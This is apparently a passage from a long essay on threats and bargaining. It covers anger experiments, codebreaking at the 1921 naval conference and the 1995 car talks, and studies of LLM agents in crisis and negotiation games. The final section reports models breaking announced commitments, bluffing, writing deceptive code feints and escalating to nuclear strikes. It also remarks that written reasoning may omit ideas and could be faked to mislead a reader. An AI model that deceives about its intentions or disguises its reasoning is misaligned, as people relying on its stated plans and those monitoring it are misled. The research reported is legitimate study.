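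*Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) tests two strong assumptions of Frank's theory. The first is that others can tell in advance who will get angry, and the second is that anger makes people willing to harm whoever provoked them, even at a loss to themselves. The first assumption holds only if real anger is hard to fake. Otherwise, people could look hot-tempered without being so, get better offers and never have to fight. If enough people did this, nobody would take the look seriously.

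Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) tested whether an angry face makes a threat more convincing in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats*, 870 people took part online as proposers in an ultimatum game over $1. Before making an offer, each proposer saw a written demand and a film clip, both supposedly from the responder. The demand was for 50% or 70% of the money, and the clip showed an actress, the same one every time, looking angry or neutral.

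Proposers who faced the 70% demand offered more if the actress looked angry, but her expression made no difference when the demand was for 50%. Reed and DeScioli argue that responders often reject less than half anyway, so a demand for half is believable without an angry face. The larger demand is harder to believe, because a responder who rejects an even split gives up 50 cents. A proposer who gives in keeps 30 cents, and one who offers an even split keeps 50 cents if the responder accepts it. So a proposer who cares only about money should give in only if the chance of rejection is above 40%. The angry face presumably raised some proposers' estimates of that chance.

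The actress was posing and never had to accept or reject an offer, so her face held no information about what would follow a low one, and the proposers who raised their offers were giving in to a bluff. As van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, the experiment shows that looking angry can bring higher offers, but not that angry people reject more offers or that anyone can tell real anger from acting. The proposers also offered more when the experimenters told them that the clip showed a "typical responder" and not their own partner, so they may have been working out how responders in general behave rather than reading a particular person.

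Other work suggests that people do treat anger as information. *Shall I Show My Emotions?* describes an experiment by Lelieveld and colleagues in which negotiators conceded more to someone who was angry about their offer, but not to someone who was angry with them personally. They used the anger about the offer to judge how far the other side would go.

Reed and DeScioli also describe a study of smiles in which the players made their own decisions. Pairs of people talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, even if the smiles looked contrived. Their partners were not reliably more likely to cooperate in return. They may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage.

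### Picking out the people who will reject

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the half of Frank's theory that the experiment with the actress could not. They photographed and filmed 131 students in Tilburg before telling them what game they would play. Each student then acted as the responder in an ultimatum game, in which the proposer could offer them either €2 or €5 out of €9. All 62 students who were offered €5 accepted. Of the 69 who were offered €2, 20 rejected it, which left both players with nothing.

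In Amsterdam, 304 other people looked at pairs of these responders, one who had rejected the low offer and one who had accepted it, and tried to pick the rejecter. Random guessing would be right half the time. Participants earned €5 for each correct answer in four randomly chosen pairs.

| What the observers judged | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Photos, all pairs | 54.8% |
| Photos, pairs whose rejecter was among the quarter of responders with the highest anger scores | 61.8% |
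| Photos, pairs whose rejecter had a below-average anger score | 47.5% |
| Silent videos, all pairs | 51.7% |
| Photos and videos, responders who had only stated in advance what they would reject | 50.5% |

Across all photos, the effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and participants did as well after seeing a photo for one second as for five. The published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), reports the photo result as 10% better than random guessing. The overall result for videos is consistent with guessing, so the extra information in videos did not help.

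The rise to 61.8% offers weaker support for Frank than it seems to, because the evidence that observers recognise the people who will get angriest depends on limited anger scores. Software that reads facial expressions could measure the anger of only 25 responders as they saw the low offer, and only 6 of those rejected it. The rejecters were angrier on average, but the difference could easily be chance. For the other 44 responders, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated anger from facial asymmetry, which had predicted anger among the 25. Asymmetry also predicted rejection, and observers tended to choose the more asymmetrical face, so the higher accuracy may show only that observers did well when this one cue was accurate. The group with the highest anger scores also included only seven rejecters.

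An accuracy of 55% would also be of little use to a proposer who cares only about money. The low offer yields €7 if accepted and the generous offer a safe €4, so the low offer is better unless the chance of rejection is above about 43%. In Tilburg, 29% of responders rejected it. If a proposer could judge individual faces with 55% accuracy, someone judged to be a rejecter would still have only a 33% chance of rejecting, and the proposer should still make the low offer. Accuracy would have to be about 65% to change that choice. Always choosing the more asymmetrical face would have been right 69% of the time, but van Leeuwen and colleagues found that rule in the same data, although a small pilot study had shown a similar pattern.

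They argue that if hot-tempered and calm people are to coexist, we should expect people to recognise rejecters with only modest accuracy. If nobody could recognise rejecters, both types would receive the same offers, and rejecters would end up poorer because they turn some down. If everyone could recognise them, accepters would receive the worse offers and become less common instead. They also cite evolutionary models in which even slight visibility of temperament greatly affects which temperaments survive. Whether this would hold for anger depends on how often people face decisions close enough for a weak clue to change them.

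The last row of the table covers a task given after the main game, in which responders stated in advance which offers they would accept from a new proposer. Observers could not tell who had set a high minimum, and facial asymmetry no longer predicted it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that responders made these decisions more calmly and with less anger. If they are right, a face may weakly predict how someone will act when provoked, but not the policy they would state in advance.

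Both experiments are about hard bargaining more than blackmail, because a rejected offer leaves neither player worse off than if they had never met. The responder's lowest acceptable offer is also both a threat and a reservation price, so an observer who reads it correctly learns both.

### Noisy commitments in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested whether people behave as Bagwell's theorem implies when a follower sees the leader's choice with slight noise. Their game had the same structure as the two-firm example used earlier, with payoffs in German marks. In the sessions with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and placed it inside an open envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn, which determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report of the choice on the outside before closing the envelope. The follower saw only the report before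 choosing. Nobody met the same partner twice, so neither side could build a reputation.

The table shows how many leaders committed themselves to high output.

| Chance of a false report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Followers who received a report of high output stood up to the leader in only 16 of 212 cases. In the equilibrium without randomisation, every follower would ignore the report and no leader would commit. But followers mostly treated the report as true, and leaders noticed this and profited from committing. The paper published in 2000, which covers four versions of the game, reaches the same conclusion.

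Experience made a large difference, as participants learned to disregard the noise. In the first round, only 10 of 31 leaders committed when the report had 10% noise, compared with 15 of 20 when it was always true. A threatener and a target who deal with each other only once are more like first-round players, so noise might still protect the target. Another limitation is that the participants were economics students, mostly from one intermediate course.

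Huck and Müller could not properly test the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured, because it requires followers to give way after some reports of normal output, and such reports were rare by the later rounds. The leaders' last-round choices were compatible with that equilibrium.

Some followers retaliated at their own expense. When the report was always true, followers answered high output with normal output in 8 of 77 cases. This lowered the follower's payment from 2.40 to 0.80 marks and the leader's from 4.80 to 1.60. One follower did this in each of the last four rounds, with no prospect of meeting the same leader again. The leaders had no way to recognise such followers. They also made no conditional threats, since each leader committed to an action and took it whatever the follower did.

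### What a reservation price gives away

In the running example, a target facing certain punishment would pay up to 40 units to avoid it. A threatener who could see that limit would ask for 39 instead of 10, but the threat would be no more credible. Seeing a limit also helps in ordinary bargaining. In Schelling's house example, a seller who knew what the house was worth to the buyer could hold out for nearly that much. But the buyer's bet against paying more than $16,000 lowers his limit, so the seller would also need to know about the bet.

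Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, used brain scans to learn what something was worth to people. A public good, such as a guard for a block of flats, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they pay. If the group shares the cost according to what each member says the good is worth, members gain by understating it. Economists have proved that no set of rules based only on what people report can do all of the following:

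- provide the good exactly when it is worth its cost;
- make honesty each member's best choice, whatever the others do;
- cover the cost from the members' payments;
- leave every member expecting to gain, or at least not to lose.

Krajbich and colleagues added brain activity as a second source of information. Ten people each played 50 rounds in a scanner, in groups of 5 to 25. In each round, a screen told them that a good the group could buy was worth either a low amount to them (up to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). A computer program tried to tell from their brain activity which kind of amount they had seen. The participants then reported "high" or "low", and if the group bought the good, they paid a higher tax when their report disagreed with the program's reading.

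The participants were almost perfectly honest. They reported a high value as high 99.5% of the time and a low value as high 3.5% of the time. The groups achieved 93% of the benefit that would have been possible if everyone's values had been public. The best possible rules without a scanner would have achieved 23%, although that figure comes from theory, not from people playing under those rules.

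The program was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it may have been doing little better than guessing. Its low accuracy did not matter, because participants received no feedback during the experiment. They had heard that the program was right 60% of the time in an earlier study, and on average they guessed that it was right 64% of the time on their own scans. With these taxes, someone with a high value does better by being honest if the accuracy is above 55%. So the belief that a machine could read them, together with the tax, was enough to keep participants honest. Halpern and Pass's translucent players likewise respond to what they believe they reveal, whether or not anyone would notice.

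Krajbich (2011) later proved that the method works with any informative signal of value, not just a brain scan. But it requires an authority that can set taxes, which two parties to a threat usually lack. Krajbich and colleagues also designed the taxes so that honest participants earn more the better the program reads them, which gives them a reason to cooperate with it, whereas a bluffer has a reason to spoil the reading. Their study used values that the experimenters had just shown on a screen, so it provides little evidence about whether a scanner could detect a plan to punish that someone had formed privately and wanted to hide.

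### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

In November 1921, the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. Japan's naval planners wanted at least 70% of the strength of the United States Navy, and the Americans insisted on no more than 60%, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. Since the American and British fleets were to be equal, the dispute was over whether the ratio of American, British and Japanese strength would be 5:5:3.5 or 5:5:3.

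During the Washington Naval Conference, the Americans were reading Japan's telegrams. A codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference, and it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages from the participating countries over a few months, according to an article on the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* history page. The historian John Ferris (2015) writes in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* that these messages included secret telegrams stating the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept for battleships and aircraft carriers. The American negotiators held out for 5:5:3 and got it. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, wanted something in return for accepting it. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference between this ratio and the one Japan had sought might decide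 whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war.

According to the U.S. Army's account, knowing Japan's limit gave the Americans a powerful negotiating position. A history from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits Yardley's bureau with revealing that Japan would settle for less than it was asking. Ferris agrees that the telegrams helped but thinks the ratio might have been the same without them. Britain and the United States both demanded that ratio from strong positions, and the New York Times had guessed how much Japan would concede. The Americans also had other sources. CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, describes American officials in Tokyo who telegraphed more than a thousand pages a month and an ambassador who sent daily reports on the Japanese press and politicians.

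It is also unclear how much Japan lost. Ferris calculates that it scrapped far fewer ships than Britain or the United States, and that it would have fallen much further behind in an unrestricted building race. Katō understood that mutual cuts could work in Japan's favour, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. A critic at the time went further in *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), republished by Teaching American History, calling the quarrel over the ratio a cloud of dust that hid Japan's real objective. Someone who can read the least the other side will accept on one issue may still misjudge what it cares about most.

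Ferris's account of Britain is a useful comparison, because Yardley's bureau had little success against secret British codes. Britain could read both Japanese and American codes, but the important telegrams did not travel over cables it could tap. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised everyone by opening the conference with a plan to scrap large numbers of warships, and the British delegate Arthur Balfour had to work out British policy while he waited to reply. Ferris judges that the British still outmanoeuvred the Americans on the details, and that codebreaking did not affect the main naval issues between them.

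Codebreaking did not produce an agreement at the 1927 Geneva conference either. Britain was by then reading the major American and Japanese codes, but the conference failed because Britain wanted more cruisers than any American government would pay to match. Knowing each side's limit can help a negotiator choose a point between them only if the limits overlap.

None of this tested whether anyone could read a threat. Japan needed to know whether the United States would really go on building if the talks failed, which would have been expensive for both countries. Ferris notes that the United States was unwilling to spend on sea power in the following years, and let its fleet fall below even what the treaty allowed. Japan may therefore have given way partly to a building programme that the Americans would not have paid for, although Congress might have paid for the ships if there had been no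 treaty.

The codebreakers had an advantage that the open-source programs of the previous section lack, because the people they read did not know how much they were revealing. Such an advantage can disappear once those people find out. Ferris reports that Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, later warned an American diplomat that Britain decoded every message to and from the American embassy in London. The Americans took much more care before the next naval conference, in 1936.

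### The car talks of 1995

In the 1995 trade talks, the United States was both the reported eavesdropper and the side making the threat. It wanted Japan to buy more American cars and parts. In 1994, its trade representative, Mickey Kantor, had demanded that Tokyo press its car industry to buy $40 billion worth of American parts. Tokyo rejected the demand, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The United States then threatened a 100% tariff on 13 models of Japanese luxury car, a burden the Cato Institute put at nearly $6 billion. Japan still refused to accept purchase targets and threatened to take the case to the World Trade Organization. The two sides compromised in Geneva hours before the deadline. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates their joint announcements to 28 June.

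A month later, *Clinton Reportedly Orders CIA to Focus on Trade Espionage* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) cited unnamed intelligence sources who said the CIA had given Kantor accurate reports on Japan's bargaining positions. The CIA would not comment. In October, the New York Times published more details, which appear in the South China Morning Post's *US spied on Japan car pact*. Every morning, intelligence officers briefed Kantor on material from the CIA's Tokyo station and from electronic eavesdropping, including private conversations between Japanese officials and car executives. The officers told him that Toyota and Nissan wanted a deal, and that the Japanese trade minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, was under pressure. At the final talks, the intelligence team worked alongside Kantor's negotiators in their hotel and advised them on how far they could push.

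If these reports are accurate, the reservation price the Americans were reading depended on their own threat. Executives who pressed for a settlement were revealing how much they feared the tariff. A threatener who hears this can safely keep the threat in place and ask for more. But Kantor did not get everything he asked for, and nobody has shown what he would have settled for without the briefings. The sources who praised the intelligence also had an interest in its reputation. Critics quoted at the time thought negotiators in each country had misjudged the political pressures on the other, which is hard to reconcile with very good intelligence.

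The Japanese side may have eavesdropped too. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported in October that American officials in Japan assumed someone was bugging them and made important calls only on secure lines. An American businessman said his firm's security team had found a listening device in his hotel room during a recent trade negotiation. According to The Moscow Times' *Japan 'Distrusts' U.S*, Japan asked Washington to investigate the reports of American spying and publicly expressed its distrust when an American official said he could not discuss intelligence.

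The most valuable secret for Japan was whether President Clinton would really impose the tariff. The tariff would have hurt American dealers and buyers as well as Japanese manufacturers, and might have led to an American defeat at the World Trade Organization. But backing down in public would have embarrassed an administration that had promised to be tough, so the tariff may have been closer to a warning than a threat. The two sides settled before the deadline, so the Americans never had to decide whether to impose it.

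## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can run the same crisis between AI agents many times and record what each agent planned before it announced anything or acted. They can therefore see whether a threat is carried out after a refusal, which nobody can now find out about the tariff threatened in the 1995 car talks. The agents in these experiments run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write out their reasoning before they answer.

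As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which a model reads the private reasoning of another model that is threatening it. Existing experiments each cover part of this situation.

### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, and then signaled an intended action and chose an actual one. The two did not have to match. The options formed a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

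Each model could see the other's signals and actions from earlier turns, but not its private reasoning. According to the paper's detailed description of a turn, neither side saw the other's current signal until both had acted, although another passage describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the detailed description is right, a signal could not influence the other side's move on that turn and could only build or damage the sender's reputation for later turns.

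Overall, the models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time. The rate was 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50% for Gemini. A mismatch can mean that a model was bluffing or that it did more than it announced. The table compares Claude's actions with its signals.

| Claude's action | Matched the signal | Did less than signalled | Did more than signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to moving nuclear weapons forward) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
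| Middle (from a nuclear test to a limited strike) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (nuclear attacks on the homeland, or threats of all-out war) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude seldom bluffed once the crisis turned nuclear. The larger risk for its rivals was that it would go further than it had said. Payne reports that they failed to adjust, although they could see the earlier mismatches between its signals and actions. But the table sorts cases by what Claude did, and an unusually aggressive action is more likely to exceed its signal than fall short of it, even if the mismatches are random. A rival would need to know what usually followed a given signal, which these figures don't show.

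Past behaviour could also mislead. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, it signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly that. (A random accident built into the simulation then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.) Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not doing what it said. A rival who could read GPT-5.2's current intention would have foreseen the strikes.

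In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's rivals correctly predicted that it would hold back, so they escalated, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Its nuclear weapons were of little use once its rivals could tell that it was unlikely to use them.

Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. These actions included strikes as well as threats, so 25% is not the success rate of threats alone. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

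The rules may explain some of this stubbornness. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and in several scenarios leaders were told they would lose their allies or their regime if they backed down. A threatener in the running example loses 5 units by punishing, whereas escalation in Payne's game wore down a side's own forces but could also win the crisis, so many of the announcements were closer to warnings than to threats.

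Payne also argues that conflict can speed up when both sides are credible. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that also found each other credible played the full 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. Each pairing played only one such game. The contrast fits a simpler explanation, that the effect of credibility depends on what each side is expected to do.

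### What the private plan adds

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a private plan before any public announcement, so they could check whether an agent had intended from the start to break its word. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. Each group played one of six games for ten rounds. In every round, the agents wrote their plans, made public announcements one after another, and chose their actions after hearing all the announcements. Agents were free to act differently from what they had announced, and they never saw each other's plans.

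How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements there, but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across games, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. A target who measured a model's honesty in one game would therefore learn little about its honesty in another.

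The private plans were much more informative. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the plan, so a reader of the plan could have predicted them.

GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, in which at least one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its breaches were planned. In most of the others, it had planned to do what it announced but changed course after hearing from the other players. This resembles the threatener who sincerely intends at noon to punish and drops the plan at one o'clock. In these cases, even an agent that could read GPT-5.2's plan perfectly would not have learned what it was going to do.

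Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the other players. The Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off than if they had kept their word. Behaviour could also change quickly. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the same game but only 6% in the second.

Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Some models treated announcements as commitments, while others treated them as not binding. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. None of the six games is about blackmail, but a model that treats announcements as commitments would presumably be easy to bluff.

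### Written reasoning as evidence of intention

A private plan is text that a model generates, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not reflect the computation behind the model's choice. Das, Dube and a co-author (2026) compared the two in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. They needed access to the model's internal workings, so they used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model far less capable than the best current ones. It played 50 repeated prisoner's dilemma games against each of five simple programs.

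The researchers split the model's written reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they asked the model which kind of opponent it was facing and what it was going to do, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They also deleted individual sentences to see whether the later reasoning changed.

Their paper cites earlier work, including a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models tend to settle on an answer early and that the text after that point has little effect. In the paper's own games, the model's belief about its opponent settled before its choice of move. The belief typically settled after 29% of the text against a program that always defected, and after 88% against one that copied the model's previous move. The choice of move typically settled only after 98%.

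A target reading a threatener's reasoning in real time might therefore have to read almost to the end, and stopping early could seriously mislead it. In 94.6% of the cases where the model ended up misidentifying the opponent that copied its moves, it had earlier held the correct answer and abandoned it.

The researchers also estimated, from the model's internal activity, which words it was inclined to produce. They found signs of ideas missing from its text, such as fear of exploitation or punishment. This omission would matter a great deal to a threatener reading a target's reasoning, because the target's fear of punishment largely decides whether it gives in.

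Messages can also change how agents reason. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examined the private logs of models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, in a game where agents could attack each other or stay peaceful. Some agents concluded that attacking was the safest first move, while others thought peace was worth trying because they didn't know how long the game would last. When the agents could send public messages, their private reasoning was less about immediate gains and more about maintaining an understanding with the other side. So a target that reads a threatener's reasoning and then replies may change the plan it read.

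In all these experiments, the other players could not see a model's reasoning, so the model had no reason to disguise it. A bluffer that knew its target could read its reasoning would do better to write that it firmly intended to punish. Like a partially transparent program, a written plan protects the target only if the threatener cannot change what it will do without also changing the text.

### Using knowledge of what the other side wants

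Payne's models and those of Shi and colleagues had to infer what the other side wanted or would do. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, but not the worst deal it would accept. A buyer and a seller, each with its own private priorities, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty.

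The researchers ran the main experiment with Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, and repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, also from 2025. The table gives the results for Qwen, with 100 negotiations in each row. A score of 0 means the outcome was as bad for the agent as walking away, and 1 means the agent got its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
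|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. The seller's score fell slightly, which could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained.

By the middle of a negotiation, informed agents had usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly in their reasoning. But sellers tended to use this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options for a feature such as the interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way did not get a higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

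Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent, before every offer, to write down what it would give and what it would ask for. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both agents were informed, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

A threatener that bargained like these sellers might know exactly how much its target feared the punishment and still not raise the demand.

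Other models do exploit such knowledge. In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and older ones such as GPT-5.1. In one experiment, two copies of the same model bargained over the price of a single item. Each knew its own limit, which was the item's cost for the seller and its value for the buyer. In some negotiations, the agents also learned whether any price could benefit both, and in others they learned each other's exact limits.

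When the agents could exchange only two messages, one made an offer and the other had to accept or reject it, as in the ultimatum game. For GPT-5.1, the table shows the seller's share of the gains in negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Who made the only offer | Agents knew only whether a deal was possible | Agents knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 68.8% | 97.3% |
| Buyer | 27.4% | 0.4% |

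Once the limits were known, the agent making the offer took almost everything, and the other agent still agreed to such deals. An agent following Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers would have accepted them only about half the time.

Longer negotiations often made the division fairer. With six messages and both limits known, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% when they started and 32.6% when the buyer did. Results for Grok 4.7 remained lopsided, with sellers getting 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when the buyer did.

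Disclosure could also prevent a breakdown while making the terms worse for one side. In four-message negotiations, revealing the exact limits raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%. But among the deals it reached, the average balance score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, where 1 is an equal split and 0 means one side takes everything. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices for conditional disclosure can have the same effect.

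Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact limits to only one of the two agents. When the informed agent moved second, it could still get less than its uninformed opponent. As with the all-seeing driver in Chicken, knowing more helped little once the other side had made its demand and the informed agent could only respond.

In another experiment, three buyers and three sellers each named a price at the same moment and could not revise it. Knowing everyone's exact price limits led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, so many trades that would have benefited both sides fell through. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when the agents knew only how the others' limits ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact limits. Grok 4.7 dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%. Incompatible demands can also prevent mutually beneficial deals in a commitment race.

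More detail sometimes helped. When agents traded two kinds of goods, learning the other side's exact values lowered the total gains for GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised them for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, where beneficial trades are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

The later study found agents pressing their advantage. This could be because haggling over one price is much simpler than negotiating ten terms, or because most of its models are newer than the ones Cosentino and colleagues used. Both studies disclosed what the agents valued but not what they intended to do, so they are better evidence of how large a demand a threatener might make than of whether a target would believe the threat.

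### Models that read and write strategies as code

An agent that submits a program reveals its intentions more directly, if the other side can understand the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models could understand 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

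The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string, so it was not just recognising the names of famous strategies. Models were less accurate at predicting programs that made random choices. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them.

Suppose a target started at even odds and could tell equally well whether a threatener's program would punish a refusal. If it then predicts no punishment, it should put the probability of punishment, p, at about 0.12. That is well below the critical risk of 0.25, so it could safely refuse. But a bluffer would try to fool whoever reads its program, and the people who wrote the test programs were not trying to do that.

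In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code before choosing a move, which makes program equilibrium possible. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten rounds in all. They played the prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

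Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive wherever it helped, including through how their code looked. A separate model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in each program. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader. However, they didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

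The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Instead, the agents themselves read the opponent's old code between rounds and wrote new programs in response. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

That habit would matter in a game with threats. A program like REFUSE protects its owner because it doesn't react to the threatener's code. If the owner rewrites it after every round, the threatener can submit EXTORT and wait for the owner to give in. Likewise, if the threatener revises its own program after each refusal, the target can keep submitting REFUSE and wait for the threatener to back down. Each side would then be trying to outlast the other. Neither game in the experiment tests this, since neither includes a demand backed by a costly punishment.

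Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agents would spread if those with higher scores became more common. In the coin game, the agents who simply maximised their scores took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm done when someone carries out a threat, which reading the other side more accurately does not do. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an example. Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him. Alice, a competitor, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she has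 wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers.

Bob therefore gives his agent an extra goal, which is to stop Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent must care about this exactly as much as it cares about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same amount and is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

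In the running example, the threatener would still lose 5 units by carrying out the punishment, but the target's owner would lose 0 instead of 40. Suppose the agent gives in to four sincere threats in five. With ordinary threats, the owner loses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 on average. With threats against the surrogate goal, the owner loses 8 on average. The threatener averages 7 in both cases.

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement. Unlike the renegotiation lottery, it doesn't change how much the threatener loses when the target refuses, so it doesn't make threats more profitable. It might still attract people who would hesitate to smear a competitor but not to burn their own money.

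The arrangement works only if Alice believes the agent will stick to it. Once she has threatened to burn her money, Bob would prefer his agent to refuse, because he has nothing to lose. If she suspects that the agent will follow Bob's real interests, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. Even a small difference in how often the agent gives in is enough to make ordinary threats the better choice. If it gave in to 80% of ordinary threats but only 75% of surrogate ones, the threatener in the running example would average 7 from ordinary threats and 6.25 from surrogate ones. So Bob has good reason to let Alice see how his agent makes decisions.

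If the agent cares equally about both outcomes, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money, and she might choose the advertisements anyway. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, his agent would refuse more of her ordinary threats, and she would carry out more of them. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version in which the agent treats both kinds of threat alike.

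The researchers used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and they corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner pays for a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the agent should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

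Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers adjusted the basic instructions to correct both problems, so the results don't show how these models would respond to threats by default. They then compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- explaining the goal in the instructions, with examples of how to recognise each kind of threat;
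- fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, on examples in which it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones;
- splitting the task into three separate queries, which detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and respond to the translation;
- using the same three queries with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

A model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat also knows that nothing bad will happen to its user, so it may be less inclined to give in. This is a version of Bob's temptation. The three-step method addresses it by using separate queries, so that the model making the decision sees only an ordinary threat.

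Fine-tuning came closest to equal treatment of the two kinds of threat, with the three-step method a close second. Simple instructions did much worse.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the models on 1,216 situations in which someone might burn money for reasons unconnected with a threat, so the surrogate goal should make no difference. The three-step method changed a model's choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. Simple instructions changed them by a little over 5 points when the model wrote out its reasoning and by more than 10 when it didn't. The instructions also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard ability tests, apparently because it more often refused to answer, but didn't affect GPT-4's performance.

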